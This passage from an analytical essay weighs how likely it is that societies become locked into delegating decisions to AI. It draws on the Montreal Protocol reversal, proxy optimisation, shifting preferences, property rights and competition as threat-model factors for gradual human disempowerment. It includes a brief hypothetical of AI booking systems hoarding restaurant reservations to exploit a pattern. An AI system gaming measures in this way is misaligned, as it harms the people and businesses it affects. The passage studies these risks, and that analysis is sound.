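Clarke took the three cases as a reason to think lock-in more likely, but also suggested that someone look for cases where the mechanisms failed to operate. Ozone-depleting chemicals are one such case. They were useful, and the damage fell on everyone, so each country had a reason to let others give them up first. In 1985 the Vienna Convention recognised ozone loss as a global problem, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (World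 Meteorological Organization, 2025) reports that every country has ratified the protocol and that levels of these substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The organization credits the long-term recovery to international action, although natural variation also helped to keep ozone losses low in 2024.

The reversal is still slow. A 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continue. NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, lists the next full assessment for the end of 2026. A forecaster would judge lock-in unlikely using the response rate from ozone, but likely using the rate from climate change. Ozone was also an easier problem, because scientists could measure the thing that people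 wanted to protect and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals without recovering a lost profession.

A tally of such cases would be a poor estimate of how often lock-in happens, because nobody has drawn them from a complete list. Clarke was looking for examples of the mechanisms at work and found three. The Montreal Protocol comes to mind because it is a famous success, while people tend to forget practices that organisations adopted, regretted and quietly dropped. If all three of Clarke's cases counted as lock-in and the Montreal Protocol were the only reversal, the rate would be 75%. With 26 more reversals that nobody thought to include, it would be 10%.

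A better check would start with technologies or measures that competing organisations adopted widely, selected without regard to their outcomes. Researchers would then record whether people came to regret each one, when they first tried to reverse it and what that cost. This would give a response rate as well as a frequency. The check would still be limited because, as Clarke points out, no earlier technology made most people unnecessary to the economy.

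### Proxies and preferences that change

Most of the models assume that the proxy is fixed, one of several shared assumptions that would affect any probability of lock-in derived from them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed revisions to the proxy, but their theorems about maximisation keep it fixed, as does Braganza's model. Organisations do replace bad proxies, and allowing for this lowers the probability of lock-in as long as they can still recognise a bad one.

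Measures also change because the people they measure adapt. Trivedi and colleagues imagine rival AI booking systems that reserve restaurant tables they may not need, and restaurants that overbook in response, until fully booked restaurants are half empty. They argue that the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and destroy it. This adaptation increases the harm, but it also makes the failure visible and reduces the advantage of using the system, so a response could come sooner. This is less reassuring when the people who adapt are patients or job applicants who never learn how a system treated them.

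Human preferences are also fixed in nearly all the models. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the systems people use partly shape what they want, so a system that satisfies their current wants may also be changing those wants. In the closing-window illustration, if the value people place on a return falls by 10% a year as they get used to AI decisions, the window closes after 4.3 years and the chance of lock-in rises from 47% to 65%.

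If people came to like the new arrangement completely, though, they would no longer prefer to leave, so by definition they would not be locked in. The measured probability of lock-in would fall to zero even though the arrangement was more secure than ever. A forecaster therefore has to say whether to use the preferences people had before they adopted the systems or the ones they have afterwards, some of which will be improvements. Dropping this assumption raises the probability under the earlier preferences and may lower it under the later ones.

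### Divided actors and insecure property

Most of the models also treat each firm or government as one decision-maker. Real organisations contain people with different interests, which can make lock-in more or less likely. A chief executive who will soon retire has little reason to accept an exit cost now. In the closing-window illustration, that is like lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8, which raised the probability of lock-in to 73%. But people inside an organisation can also expose problems, as police officers did when they revealed that crime reports in New York had been altered. If AI systems replaced the officers, such disclosures would become less likely, while executives would still have short horizons. Over time, treating each organisation as one decision-maker therefore probably makes the models too optimistic about avoiding lock-in.

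Secure property rights matter most to the strategy-stealing argument, which holds that people keep their influence because they keep their resources and invest them as well as anyone else. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up to the paper with Kulveit, lists this argument among the main objections to that paper's account and compares it to buying an index fund. Douglas does not expect property rights to keep people influential by default, and complains that many existing models more or less take them as axioms. A state that no longer depended on its citizens' work or taxes might have less reason to protect their property.

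Dropping this assumption therefore raises the probability of lock-in in most cases. But secure rights also protect the owners of AI systems, so a government that could take over a company or cancel its contracts would find it easier to force a return, as Britain did with the coal wagons. The effect depends on whether the power to override owners stays with people who answer to the public.

### What competition leaves out

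Nearly every model in which organisations adopt harmful practices assumes that competition drives them to do so. Douglas warns that readers who blame the whole problem on competition may think controlling competition would solve it. Some patterns of behaviour tend to increase their influence even without competitors, and new technology can make people act against their own interests even when nobody gains an advantage, as certain drugs do. A monopoly's staff, for example, might stop checking an AI system because checking is dull.

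Douglas suggests two thought experiments to separate the effects of competition from other causes. In the first, AI delegates that serve people faithfully can negotiate any mutually beneficial bargain at no cost. The five firms in the adoption game would then agree at once to keep human review, and Douglas thinks such bargaining would greatly reduce many, but not all, dangers from AI. In the second, a single powerful world government regulates all competition. Its officials would still build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes, and AI systems could help them.

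Motives other than competition raise the probability of lock-in if they lead people to delegate to AI even when no rival forces them to. In the illustration, a law that ended the contest between firms would bring back human review. If the firms had also delegated out of convenience, they might later drift back to AI, and one response would not be enough. But people also have motives to resist the pressure to delegate, such as pride in their work, loyalty to patients or pupils, and dislike of being managed by a machine. In Braganza's model, a modest concern for the real goal was enough to stop the drift towards the proxy partway. A model that added only the motives that favour delegation would be as one-sided as a model that included only competition.
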